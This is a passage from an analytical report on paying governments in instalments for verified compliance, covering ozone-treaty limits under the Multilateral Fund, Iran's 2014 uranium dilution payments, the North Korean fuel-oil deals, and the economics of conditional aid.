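| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The 2021 excess was only 0.03 ODP tonnes, or about half a tonne of HCFC-22. Even at the rate of US$124 per ODP kilogram that the drafters probably intended for Iran, the penalty would have been US$3,720. A figure so close to the limit could mean that officials controlled imports carefully and slightly exceeded the limit, or that they started from the limit when they filled in the form. The plan's limit was generous, since the treaty's normal limit for 2021 was about 50.7 tonnes.

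In 2023 the plan required the country to stop production for a year and cut consumption well below the treaty's limit, perhaps to make up for earlier excesses. The country missed both targets. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it also failed to report its 2022 and 2023 figures on time, although it later supplied those for 2023. The Implementation Committee repeatedly asked for an explanation of the 2021 excess and a revised plan, but received neither.

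The parties cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024. In November 2025 they moved to item C and suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties. The decision, which UNEP reproduces, describes this as a way to "assist" the country in returning to compliance. Trade can resume once North Korea's reported data show that it is back within its HCFC limits, or earlier if the parties decide to allow it.

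By then the Fund had little money left to withhold. The Ozone Secretariat reports that approvals for North Korea totalled US$23.39 million by the end of 2025 and payments totalled US$23.02 million by the end of 2024, so at most about US$371,000 of the approved money was still unpaid. The only project it lists as ongoing is UNIDO's HCFC plan, worth US$547,516 including fees.

The trade ban could have a much larger effect. North Korea consumed 51.43 ODP tonnes in 2024 and produced 21.61, so net imports supplied the other 29.82, or 58 per cent. If those imports stopped and production stayed the same, consumption would fall to 21.61 tonnes, below the treaty's 2025 limit of about 25. But production would still be more than twice the 2025 production limit of about 9 tonnes, and a shortage of imports would give producers a reason to make more. The ban also depends on customs officers in neighbouring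 countries, and on figures from a government that has often reported late.

The blocked money may have contributed to the missed limits, since the Committee deferred the projects in 2010 and the country missed its first limit in 2013. But a government that could not keep in touch with the Fund may also have struggled to control its importers, with or without the money. Its reported consumption still fell by 43 per cent between 2013 and 2024, though sanctions and a weak economy may have caused some of that fall by making refrigerant and new air conditioners harder to buy. The effect on incentives is clearer, because the Fund could no longer credibly promise to reward compliance once payment depended on the Security Council.

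### Countries above their first HFC limit

Under the Kigali Amendment, the first group of developing countries had to freeze HFC consumption at the baseline in 2024. In late 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) looked at 122 countries with recent data and found 14 above their baselines. Eleven were at least 25 per cent over, including two that had consumed more than twice their baseline. Eight of the 14 already had approved funding plans.

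EIA's passage on the 14 names only Saint Lucia. The parties had postponed any finding of non-compliance for that country until its 2026 data arrive. The parties' documents name others. The figures for Zambia come from a draft decision in the Ozone Secretariat's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee*.

| Country | 2024 limit (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Reported consumption | Excess | Response |
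|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 343% | Revise the baseline or submit a plan of action |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 25,280 | 45,975 | 82% | Revise its plan of action, with a caution |
| Zambia | 699,513 | 857,857 | 23% | Explain the excess, with a caution (draft) |

Under all three decisions, international assistance should continue, subject to some cooperation from the country. Mali had by far the largest excess but received no caution, because it says its baseline is wrong.

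Saint Vincent first proposed to return to compliance in 2035. The parties pointed out that this was a long time and asked it to submit a new plan of action once the Fund had approved its HFC funding plan. So a country already over its limit will negotiate its payments before its return to compliance. This is reasonable if the country needs the money to comply, but the Executive Committee must then either set limits that Saint Vincent is already exceeding or allow more than the treaty does.

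The excess in Saint Vincent is only about 14 tonnes of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, or roughly what one shipping container can carry. Imports count as consumption when they arrive, so in a country this small, a single delivery in December instead of January can decide whether the government has complied. A penalty for each tonne over the limit would be as heavy for an early delivery as for a real rise in use.

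Mali has a different problem, which concerns its HFC baseline. For this group of countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline. If a government failed to count some imports in those years, its limit is permanently too low. Mali's 2024 consumption would be within its limit only if its 2020–2022 average were about 1.37 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent higher.

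The parties do approve large corrections. In November 2025 they revised figures for 11 countries, most of them upwards. Nigeria's average HFC consumption for the baseline years rose from about 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes, and Morocco's rose by 71 per cent. Brazil reduced its figure for 2022 by 12 per cent. Guinea raised its HFC figures and cut its old HCFC figures by about 95 per cent, so its overall baseline hardly changed.

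A corrected baseline can make an excess disappear without any change in what the country uses. That is fair if the original figure was wrong, but a government facing a breach has much more reason to search its old files for imports it missed than for imports it counted twice.

The Implementation Committee told Armenia and Somalia that their proof was insufficient. It suggested that Armenia could have its baseline years checked as part of the Fund's independent verification, which would give the Committee better evidence than a ministry's own search. Somalia has agreed to keep its 2029 target unchanged even if the parties raise its baseline by 16 per cent. Other agreements could do the same, since a fixed target removes much of the incentive to inflate the baseline.

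The reported figures also raise doubts about countries that did comply. EIA's table covers 11 countries that submitted new plans in December 2025, and three of them reported 2024 consumption almost exactly at the limit.

| Country | Limit (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Reported consumption in 2024 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 3,878,000 | 3,877,981 | 19 |
| Botswana | 389,992 | 389,849 | 143 |
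| Eritrea | 169,249 | 169,236 | 13 |

Angola's margin equals about 13 kilograms of HFC-134a, or roughly one cylinder. In Botswana, consumption had risen to the limit from an average of 154,645 tonnes in 2020–2022. Each government may have issued quotas for its entire limit, and importers may have used them all. Importers have a reason to fill their quotas before the limits fall. Alternatively, officials may have adjusted the totals to fit the limits. Both explanations are consistent with the reported totals, so a verifier would have to compare individual licences with customs entries to tell them apart.

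It is still uncertain what the Executive Committee will do about the eight countries with approved plans. Most HFC agreements are too recent to have been tested, since the test comes only with the second tranche. The Committee had approved 73 plans before its December 2025 meeting, where only Niger, Turkmenistan and Mexico requested a second tranche. The secretariat recommended approving the requests from Niger and Turkmenistan without discussion.

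The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the Committee approved new or continuing HFC plans in 12 countries in July 2026, and mentions no tranche withheld because of excess consumption. This is weak evidence that the Committee is not enforcing the limits, since announcements focus on approvals and an agency that expects a refusal will probably delay its request. The first sign of enforcement may be a second tranche that is missing from the agenda when it is due.

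EIA, which usually presses for stricter limits, asked that these countries be given help to return to compliance. The excesses are still hard to blame on harsh terms, because 61 of the 73 approved plans allow more consumption in 2029 than the country averaged in 2020–2022. The Fund's secretariat calculated that, measured against countries' most recent consumption, almost all the approved plans would do the climate more harm than good, because consumption could still grow. It added that this comparison ignores the growth that the plans prevent. Countries that exceed limits this loose probably have poor baseline data, weak control over imports or very fast growth. Withholding money would give a government a reason to improve its data and import controls, but might also leave it without the means to do so.

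### Does withholding change behaviour?

To measure the effect of withholding, an evaluator would need to compare countries that lost a tranche with similar countries that missed the same limit but were paid anyway. Three penalties are too few for this comparison. Countries that lose money also tend to have wars, disasters or weak ministries, so a simple comparison would make withholding look harmful even if it helped. If the threat of withholding kept every country within its limits, there would be no cases to compare.

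The Fund's evaluations address related questions. In 2009 the Committee discussed an evaluation of the final CFC plans in countries that consumed little, mainly to draw lessons for the coming HCFC plans. Evidence that the Fund's verification works well would not show whether the threat of withholding payments works either. A credible threat requires good verification, but verification would be useful even if the Committee never withheld anything, because it helps governments find errors in their own records.

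By EIA's count, developing countries' latest combined HCFC consumption was 12,857 ODP tonnes, about 45 per cent below the limit of roughly 23,300 in force until the end of 2024. A government that cut consumption only to protect its next tranche would have stopped near its limit. Some of the gap may exist because some multi-year agreements set stricter limits than the treaty and prudent governments leave a margin, but its size suggests that something besides the fear of losing money was also reducing demand.

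Once the main manufacturers of air conditioners switch to another refrigerant, a small importing country will receive the new models whether or not it has an agreement with the Fund. Better substitutes can also make a conversion last after the funding ends. In five recent projects, companies replaced HFC-134a in refrigerators with hydrocarbons and reported energy savings of 10 to 20 per cent, which gives them no reason to switch back. But when a Chinese refrigerator maker changed its foam chemical, the new one cost more, the company needed more of it to keep the foam strong, and it had to pay for better storage. The company will be tempted to return to the old chemical for as long as the price difference lasts, so someone will have to keep checking that it hasn't.

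Administrative help may matter as much as the tranches do. By mid-2010 the Executive Committee had approved US$85.3 million for ozone offices in 144 countries. In Iraq, for example, the help came before the multi-year agreement. UNEP and UNIDO worked with the government until it had joined the treaty and set up import licences, and the Committee approved a national phase-out plan only after that, in July 2009. The threat of losing a tranche cannot explain those first steps, though the hope of getting one may have contributed.

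In a 2025 decision, the parties attributed the successful phase-out of most controlled substances largely to import and export licences. By then, 162 of the 169 parties to the Kigali Amendment had reported a licensing system for HFCs. The Fund's contracts probably contributed, because a working licence system is a condition for HCFC tranches and the same customs officers can apply it to HFCs. But the treaty also requires licensing, including in rich countries that receive no tranches.

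Countries outside the Fund offer a rough comparison. Kazakhstan is not an Article 5 country, so it has no tranche to lose, yet it kept to its plan of action in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Tajikistan, also outside the Fund, exceeded its HFC limit by 8 per cent in 2023. Two countries are limited evidence, but Kazakhstan's record shows that public plans and repeated questions can be enough to keep a country on its plan without the threat of losing a tranche.

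Trade measures are the remaining explanation, and the hardest to separate from the rest. The threat of them applies to every agreement, whether or not the Fund has money left to pay. For most countries the threat has not been carried out, so its effect is as hard to observe as that of an unused penalty clause. The ban on HCFC trade with North Korea should produce better evidence. The first full year under the ban is 2026, and North Korea has to report its figures for that year by 30 September 2027.

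## Instalments for verified nuclear steps in Iran and North Korea

Governments can replace CFCs with another refrigerant, but they have no substitute for the option of a nuclear weapon, which they lose by giving up enriched uranium or plutonium. From the start, their adversaries will also expect them to cheat. Two sets of agreements have tested payment for verified steps under these conditions. In 2014 six powers let Iran draw on its own frozen oil revenue as inspectors confirmed limits on its nuclear programme. Under agreements reached in 1994 and 2007, North Korea received heavy fuel oil for shutting down its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon.

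### The uranium that Iran agreed to dilute

Iran reached an interim nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 24 November 2013. The deal, set out in E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), took effect on 20 January 2014. It froze much of Iran's nuclear programme for six months, renewable by consent, while the two sides negotiated a permanent settlement. It made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, responsible for verification.

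The most pressing problem was Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium with about 90 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent is much closer to weapons grade than it may appear, because enrichment has already removed most of the unwanted material. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235, but so does only 5 kg of uranium at 20 per cent. Katzman, Kerr and colleagues (2015), in *Iran*, a report for the US Congress, estimate that reaching 20 per cent takes roughly 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

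Iran had 209.1 kg of uranium enriched up to 20 per cent as uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges can enrich further. It agreed to dilute half of it to 5 per cent or less within three months and to convert the rest to a solid oxide within six. Mixing 1 kg at 20 per cent with about 3.5 kg of natural uranium gives 4.5 kg at 5 per cent. Inspectors can check this milestone by weighing and sampling the material before and after processing.

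### Eight payments in six months

In return, the six powers gave Iran access to US$4.2 billion of its own money, held in banks abroad. The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014) reproduces the US government's schedule. Each payment depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments, and three also had a specific condition.

| Due in 2014 | Payment (US$ million) | Specific condition | Running total (US$ million) |
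|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 550 | None | 550 |
| 1 March | 450 | Half of the required dilution complete | 1,000 |
| 7 March | 550 | None | 1,550 |
| 10 April | 550 | None | 2,100 |
| 15 April | 450 | All of the required dilution complete | 2,550 |
| 14 May | 550 | None | 3,100 |
| 17 June | 550 | None | 3,650 |
| 20 July | 550 | All commitments fulfilled | 4,200 |

Iran received no money on the first day, whereas its HCFC contract paid most of the grant early. The dilution payments made up 21 per cent of the total, or about US$8.6 million for each kilogram diluted. The two sides used no formula to set that figure. They were bargaining over how long Iran would need to make a weapon, and the uranium had no market price on which to base the payments.

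The payments were never more than 34 days apart, which limited what either side could lose. If Iran had broken the deal on 16 April, it would have forfeited US$1.65 billion, or 39 per cent of the money. If the powers had stopped paying that day, Iran would still have had most of the other half of its stock unconverted. In Iran Watch's transcript of a call with reporters, *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan* (2014), a US official said the last three payments were large enough to preserve "significant leverage".

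Frequent payments require inspectors to check compliance often. Inspectors gained daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They also gained at least monthly access to the unfinished reactor at Arak, which they had previously visited about once every three months. The IAEA reported each month to a joint commission of the parties.

Paying Iran with its own money was practical because no parliament had to vote for the funds. The six powers gave up only a little future leverage, since the instalments released around 4 per cent of the roughly US$100 billion that Iran had abroad and could not freely use. At US$700 million a month, releasing it all would have taken almost 12 years.

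The agreement had no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund's penalty clause. It called the commitments on both sides "voluntary measures". The US officials said that a breach would end the relief and bring new sanctions, but declined to speculate about what a particular violation would lead to. If Iran had diluted 95 kg by the deadline instead of 104.5 kg, the powers would have had to either overlook the shortfall or hold back US$450 million.

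### Matching reversible steps with reversible relief

Neither side wanted to move first, so the negotiators separated the steps that a government could quickly undo from those it could not. Gary Samore, a former White House adviser on nuclear weapons, described this solution in the Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014).

Both sides took their reversible steps on 20 January. Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent, disconnected the centrifuges it had linked for that purpose and kept its idle machines switched off. The powers suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, car manufacturing and precious metals, and stopped pressing Iran's remaining customers to buy less oil. If talks collapsed, Iran could restart the machines within days and the powers could restore the sanctions about as fast, so neither side would be much worse off for having taken these steps.

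Dilution is hard to undo because Iran would have to enrich the uranium again. Money is also hard to recover once a central bank has spent it. The negotiators therefore exchanged dilution for money in small portions. US officials called their relief "reversible", which was true of the suspended sanctions and of payments still to come, but not of cash already transferred.

The conversion to oxide fitted this scheme less well. Oxide cannot go into a centrifuge, but it is still enriched to 20 per cent, and a chemical plant can turn it back into hexafluoride. Albright and Izewicz (2014), in *Iran’s Near 20 Percent Stock*, estimated that this would take months. They also calculated that this oxide and the oxide Iran had made earlier would together be enough for one weapon if Iran reconverted and further enriched them. Iran had agreed not to build a reconversion line, and inspectors would probably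 have noticed one at a declared site, but the half of the original hexafluoride converted to oxide would still take Iran much less work to recover than the diluted half.

The extension agreed in July 2014 dealt with part of this. According to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), Iran agreed to turn 25 kg of the oxide into reactor fuel by 24 November, which would make the material even harder to recover. It also agreed to dilute at least three tonnes of uranium enriched to 2 per cent. Iran received US$2.8 billion over the four months, the same monthly rate as before, so it was paid nothing extra for the additional steps.

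### What Iran and the six powers delivered

Iran diluted its uranium on time. The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014) of 20 March shows 74.6 kg diluted by 15 March. The IAEA recorded 104.56 kg by 14 April, and the payment that depended on this was due the next day, but the monthly report with that figure did not come out until 17 April. A payer on such a tight schedule needs either faster confirmation than a monthly report or a few days' grace.

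The final accounts balanced to a tenth of a kilogram, as the IAEA set out in August:

| Where the 209.1 kg went | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Diluted by 14 April | 104.56 |
| Residue in cylinders, diluted later | 3.81 |
| Fed into conversion to oxide | 100 |
| Kept under IAEA seal for calibrating instruments | 0.63 |
| Samples taken by inspectors | 0.1 |

Another commitment ran late without holding up a payment. Iran had promised to convert newly made 5 per cent uranium to oxide so that its stock of hexafluoride would not grow, but it first had to finish the conversion plant. Iran postponed commissioning beyond 9 April, and on 20 June the IAEA could report only that commissioning had begun. The spring payments went ahead because the commitment was not due until 20 July, and only the last US$550 million was at risk if the plant was not ready. The US government judged in July that Iran had capped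 the stock as promised, and by August the plant had taken in 1,505 kg.

As with the CFC closures, the reports confirm only what happened at Iran's "declared facilities". The deal tried to go further by giving inspectors access to uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Iran could use new centrifuges only to replace broken ones, so inspectors could compare the number made with the number that broke. If the workshops assembled 120 machines in six months and 115 failed, the figures would be consistent. If they assembled 300, Iran would have 185 to spare for a hidden plant. Samore thought this could be among the hardest provisions to verify, since the comparison fails if inspectors do not know about a workshop. Even so, Katzman and colleagues report that the IAEA found Iran in compliance throughout 2014 and in January 2015.

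The payers were less consistent. Iran's oil customers had to send the money through banks that had spent two years avoiding Iranian business. Japan deposited the US$450 million due on 1 March four days late, according to The Peninsula's *Japan makes $450m oil payment to Iran* (2014). South Korea was to send the next US$550 million on 7 March, according to Trade Arabia's *S Korea to pay Iran $550m under nuke deal* (2014). Iran wanted the last three payments from India, which had no working channel for them. BusinessDay reported that Indian refiners eventually paid rupees to a state-controlled bank and, after several further transactions, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates paid Iran in dirhams. The full US$4.2 billion had still arrived by the end of July, according to The Peninsula's *Iran gets $1bn under extended nuclear deal* (2014).

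The suspended sanctions were worth much less than expected. The US government had estimated that trade in petrochemicals, metals and cars would bring Iran about US$2.5 billion in six months. It later put the earnings from petrochemicals and cars at only about US$400 million. The sanctions could return in July. This protected the powers, but it also reduced the value of the relief they could offer, because foreign companies and banks had good reason to stay away.

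The instalments alone probably did not keep Iran to the deal. Iran had already largely stopped expanding its enrichment programme during the talks that led up to it, and it stood to gain much more from the end of sanctions on its oil and banks. The payments did let each government show its critics at home that the other was delivering. The deal ran smoothly, but it improved safety less than that might suggest. In March 2015, Iran was still estimated to need only about two months to produce enough material for one weapon.

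### Fuel oil for a freeze at Yongbyon

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down a small reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from its spent fuel, and to stop building two larger reactors. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), it would get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making plutonium for weapons, by 2003. Until the first was ready, it would get 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tonnes a year from 1996. The United States, South Korea and Japan created the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the reactors and the oil.

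Oil was a logical form of payment because North Korea said it needed its reactors for electricity, and heavy fuel oil burns well in power-station boilers but is of little use in tanks or aircraft. KEDO could also check where the oil went. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described meters on the boilers at the seven plants that were allowed to burn it. However, the meters could not show what happened to the coal that the oil replaced, and reports that North Korea had diverted some of the oil led to a further audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999).

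KEDO had promised 500,000 tonnes of oil a year regardless of price, so it carried the risk of a price rise. By July 1999 it had delivered 1.9 million tonnes for about US$222 million, or roughly US$117 a tonne. At that price a year's oil cost about US$58 million. If the price rose to US$200 a tonne, the same quantity would cost US$100 million, and a budget fixed at US$58 million would run out in the seventh month. KEDO also had to supply another 500,000 tonnes for every year the first reactor was delayed, so the commitment had no fixed end date.

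KEDO relied on voluntary contributions and soon fell behind. At a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 105-652*), the chairman put its debts at US$47 million, enough to buy about 400,000 tonnes of oil at the average price. He said that North Korea had begun maintenance at the closed plutonium plant because the oil was late. This made the threat of a restart more credible while leaving the freeze in place. When KEDO missed an October deadline, North Korea's public reaction was mild, which the Arms Control Association noted might be because North Korea had contributed to the delay.

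North Korea also received the oil each year for maintaining the same freeze. The agreement did not divide the deliveries into instalments for successive steps, and it postponed for at least five years both the dismantling of the plants and the inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites. Inspectors could have used the waste to determine how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994.

### How the first oil deal ended

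In October 2002 US officials said that North Korea had admitted to having a uranium enrichment programme, which offers a second route to a weapon. North Korea later denied the admission. KEDO's board suspended the oil deliveries in November, according to Brookings (2006). North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then said that it had separated plutonium from the spent fuel, which had been under inspection for eight years. According to *A Bridge Too Far* (2006), KEDO suspended the reactor project in 2003 and closed in 2006.

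The inspectors at Yongbyon monitored a freeze on the plutonium facilities and missed nothing there. Enrichment can take place in an ordinary-looking building elsewhere. The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, but oil deliveries did not depend on checks for it.

This left the payers choosing in November 2002 between sending more oil to a government they believed was breaking its promises and cutting off the payment for a freeze that was still holding. No part of the payment was tied to enrichment, so they could not withhold that part alone. Stopping the oil penalised North Korea for the suspected enrichment programme, which carried on unseen, but it also removed the reward for leaving the plutonium alone. Continuing to pay would have been hard to defend in Washington, but plutonium was the quicker route to a bomb,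 and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

### The 2007 deal: fuel for shutdown and disablement

Four months after the test, negotiators tried again in talks that also included China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. Their agreement of 13 February 2007 corrected the main fault of the 1994 deal by dividing the oil between steps. North Korea would receive 50,000 tonnes for shutting and sealing the Yongbyon plants and readmitting inspectors within 60 days. It would receive the equivalent of another 950,000 tonnes for fully declaring its nuclear programmes and for "disablement", or damage that would take months to repair. Disablement was a compromise, harder to reverse than sealing the plants but short of the demolition that North Korea would not yet accept.

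North Korea took the first step three months late because of a separate dispute over about US$25 million frozen at a bank in Macau. It refused to act until it recovered the money, and other banks were afraid to handle the transfer even after the US government had approved it. North Korea shut down the reactor in July 2007, as the first oil arrived, and the IAEA confirmed the shutdown within days.

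Early in the second phase, American technicians went to Yongbyon to supervise the work, and North Korea completed most of the 11 agreed disablement measures. But it could unload and store only limited amounts of oil, so the other governments agreed to send part of the aid as steel and power-station equipment, which took longer to arrange. Japan withheld its share because of a dispute over Japanese citizens North Korea had abducted decades earlier. North Korea complained that the aid was lagging and slowed the removal of fuel rods from the reactor, so each side could cite the other's delay to justify its own.

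The declaration caused the breakdown. North Korea handed it over in June 2008, six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day in front of television cameras. The demolition was easy to verify, but it did not show whether the declared quantity of plutonium, a little under 40 kg, was correct. Inspectors wanted samples of the reactor's graphite and of the nuclear waste to check that figure, and they also wanted access to undeclared sites. Years of neutron bombardment change the impurities in graphite, so a laboratory can estimate how long a reactor ran and how much plutonium it could have made.

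The February agreement had required a complete declaration but included no method for verifying it. The United States then made a verification plan a condition of removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and North Korea replied that it had never agreed to one in this phase. It stopped the disablement work in August. The United States removed it from the list in October based on a partly verbal understanding, but in December North Korea refused to commit in writing to sampling. The United States said fuel shipments would stop, at a point when about three-quarters of the promised aid had been delivered. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and in May it tested a second nuclear device.

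### Which failures better payment terms could have prevented

The late oil deliveries to North Korea in the 1990s were the clearest failure of payment. A reserve fund, or a commitment set in dollars instead of tonnes, would have prevented much of the delay. The Macau dispute and India's lack of a bank channel to pay Iran were similar failures, because a government had decided to pay but could not transfer the money. These failures did limited damage. North Korea maintained the freeze while KEDO was in arrears, and Iran kept converting uranium while its oil customers looked for a bank to handle their payments.

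Better terms would have helped in 2008 too, though perhaps not enough. The negotiators could have settled the sampling rules before any oil was shipped and held back most of the oil until North Korea allowed sampling. But North Korea might then have refused the whole agreement and kept Yongbyon open. It may have refused sampling because it was hiding plutonium, but it may also have wanted to keep its adversaries guessing or to sell the same concession later at a higher price.

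Political change did more harm in 2002. According to Brookings, the Bush administration was already moving away from the Agreed Framework before the enrichment claim, and the claim gave it a reason to act on doubts it already had. A schedule of deliveries cannot bind a later government that thinks the agreement was a mistake. The same problem arose with Iran. A comprehensive agreement replaced the interim one in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

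Concealment was the problem that payment terms could least have prevented. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, in a building that inspectors had monitored until the previous year. North Korea had installed the machines so quickly that the visitors concluded it must have spent many years developing them at a site that no inspector had seen.

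## What the cases share and why conditional payment sometimes fails

In all these cases, verification worked at the sites the recipient had declared. China's listed CFC plants closed, Iran diluted its uranium, and the Yongbyon reactor stayed off while inspectors monitored it. The agreements differed more in what inspectors couldn't see, how much the recipient still hoped to gain, and whether the payers kept paying.

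The table compares five of the cases. The "hardest step" is a judgement about which step the recipient had most reason to put off.

| | Iran, HCFCs (stage I) | China, CFC plants | Iran, uranium (January–July 2014) | North Korea, 1994 deal | North Korea, 2007 deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured | National consumption, from records | Production at declared plants | Uranium diluted or converted, centrifuges kept off | A freeze on the plutonium plants | Shutdown, disablement and a declaration |
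| Who verified | A verifier selected by UNDP | World Bank and independent auditors | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA and US technicians |
| How often | Before tranche requests | Yearly | Daily access, monthly reports | Throughout the freeze | At each step |
| What was paid | US$9.99 million | US$150 million | US$4.2 billion of Iran's own money | 500,000 tonnes of oil a year, with two reactors promised | Up to 1 million tonnes of oil, or its equivalent |
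| Share before the hardest step | All, before the 2018 limit | About 80%, before the 2007 closure, if the yearly sums were equal | Half, before dilution was complete | All the oil delivered, before any dismantling | About three-quarters, before sampling |
| Slippage | None reported | None reported by 2007, and no known cut after the illegal production | A late conversion plant held up no payment | Payers delivered late, then stopped over enrichment | Both sides slowed down, then fuel shipments stopped |
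| Result | Completed, according to UNDP | Plants closed early, hidden production followed | Dilution finished on time | Eight-year freeze, then a restart | Inspectors expelled, second nuclear test |

Withholding money does not by itself explain which agreements succeeded. Iran's HCFC agreement scheduled every payment before its strictest limit took effect, while the payers in the 2007 deal with North Korea still held a quarter of the aid when it collapsed. But Iran's importers could buy other refrigerants, and its government could expect another grant. North Korea would have had to let inspectors test its account of its plutonium, and the remaining fuel was a small reward for that. Payment terms probably matter most between these extremes, where compliance is a burden to the recipient but the payer can offer enough to outweigh it.

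### Effort goes to what the payer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time teaching creative thinking and writing. The paper shows that a fixed wage can then be better than a bonus, even when the measure is good and the worker responds strongly to money. The case for rewarding the measured task weakens as the neglected tasks become harder to measure.

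In a simple version of the model, pay is *w = ax + b*, where *x* is the measured result, *a* the reward per unit and *b* a fixed sum. The measurement contains a random error with variance σ². A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for an uncertain income, which costs ½*ra*²σ², where *r* measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk. Doubling the reward per unit quadruples this cost. In Saint Vincent, where one early shipping container can determine whether the country complies with its HFC limit, a steep penalty would largely punish the government for shipping dates.

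The 1994 deal with North Korea is the clearest case of a neglected task, because the oil deliveries depended on freezing the plutonium program but not on avoiding uranium enrichment. A government that wanted a weapon had a strong reason to shift its effort to enrichment. It might have done so even without the oil, so the payments don't fully explain the shift.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two remedies that do not require better measurement. An employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one. The Fund does this when it requires import licences and quotas, which bind companies that receive none of its money. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone on weaker ones. According to UNEP, the Fund can finance national ozone offices through separate two-year grants, which partly splits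 the job. An official whose budget does not depend on a low consumption figure has less to lose by finding smuggled imports.

### Why payers often pay anyway

A threat to withhold money works only if the payer would rather keep the money than spend it. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, doubted that this is true of aid donors. He studied some 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which governments received aid in exchange for economic reforms. He found no correlation between the share of promised money that donors paid out and whether governments carried out the reforms.

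His explanation is that donors first allocate money to a country and decide later whether to release it. By then the money has no other use, so refusing to pay gains the donor nothing. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, cites supporting evidence from Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where many country departments spent as much as 40 per cent of their yearly budget in the last two months. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well someone's past projects had performed.

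The Executive Committee is in a somewhat stronger position because it approves one tranche at a time, and money it does not approve stays in the Fund for other countries or the next budget. But its members also want every country to comply, and a smaller grant can make compliance less likely. That conflict may help explain why the Committee seldom uses the penalty clause. It used the clause only once at its three meetings between November 2009 and July 2010.

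Svensson's remedy is to make recipients compete. A donor with US$100 million for five countries would promise the whole sum to the group and divide it according to performance, instead of promising each country US$20 million. Withholding money from one country would then benefit another. Comparing the countries also helps the donor judge effort, because a world recession would affect all five. Svensson acknowledges possible objections, including collusion among recipients and resistance from aid managers who would lose discretion.

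Making countries compete for money would suit the Fund badly, because the Fund needs every country to comply. The country that came last would get the least money to reduce its emissions, even though those emissions might matter most. Comparing countries could still help the Committee decide whether an excess resulted from weak enforcement or from a market change that affected every country.

*Conditionality and Aid Effectiveness Re-evaluated* concludes more generally that conditions will not secure lasting reform from a government that does not want it, and that donors do better supporting reform than trying to force it. The ozone record mostly fits this, since many countries cut their HCFC consumption well below the limits they had to meet to be paid.

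### Leverage during and after an agreement

Even a determined payer has nothing to withhold after the last payment. Under Iran's HCFC agreement, that payment was due three years before the final limit. Projects that pay factories to destroy waste gases have the same weakness, because the owner can switch off the incinerator when the money stops. Öko-Institut (2014) assessed five ways to prevent this, including national regulation, emissions trading and continued funding from abroad. It recommended policies that would require or reward destruction over the long term, including at plants not yet built. With a legal requirement, the payer doesn't have to keep paying forever, but the requirement works only if it is enforced, as the illegal workshops in China showed.

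Either side can also exploit the other if the other acts first. Suppose a plant will earn its owner US$8 million over its remaining life, and a payer promises the owner US$10 million to demolish it. Once the plant is gone, the owner has no bargaining power, and the payer could offer US$5 million instead. If the payer pays in full first, the owner can keep both the money and the plant.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Williamson, and Grossman and Hart, used this kind of bargaining to explain why companies merge. Governments cannot merge to escape the problem, so they have to divide the exchange into small steps. In 2014, for example, the largest single payment to Iran was 13 per cent of the total.

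Under the 2007 deal with North Korea, each side could accuse the other of this, because the dispute over sampling reached a crisis when most of the disablement work was done and most of the fuel had arrived.

### The evidence on results-based aid

In Uganda in the 1990s, public spending on primary schools rose substantially, but official reports showed no increase in enrolment. Svensson uses this example to show how little donors knew about what their money achieved. Paying for results is one possible solution. The best-known argument for it is Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff's 2010 book *Cash on Delivery*. *Cash on Delivery* proposes that a donor pay a fixed sum for each unit of progress, such as each additional child who completes primary school and takes a test. The government would choose how to achieve it, and an independent auditor would check the numbers.

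Under the proposal, the recipient takes on much of the risk of failure but does not have to negotiate every purchase with the donor. The donor also needs a good measure of results. If it paid US$100 for each extra child who finished school, a ministry could earn more by teaching well or by letting weaker pupils pass, and the donor could not tell which from the completion figure alone.

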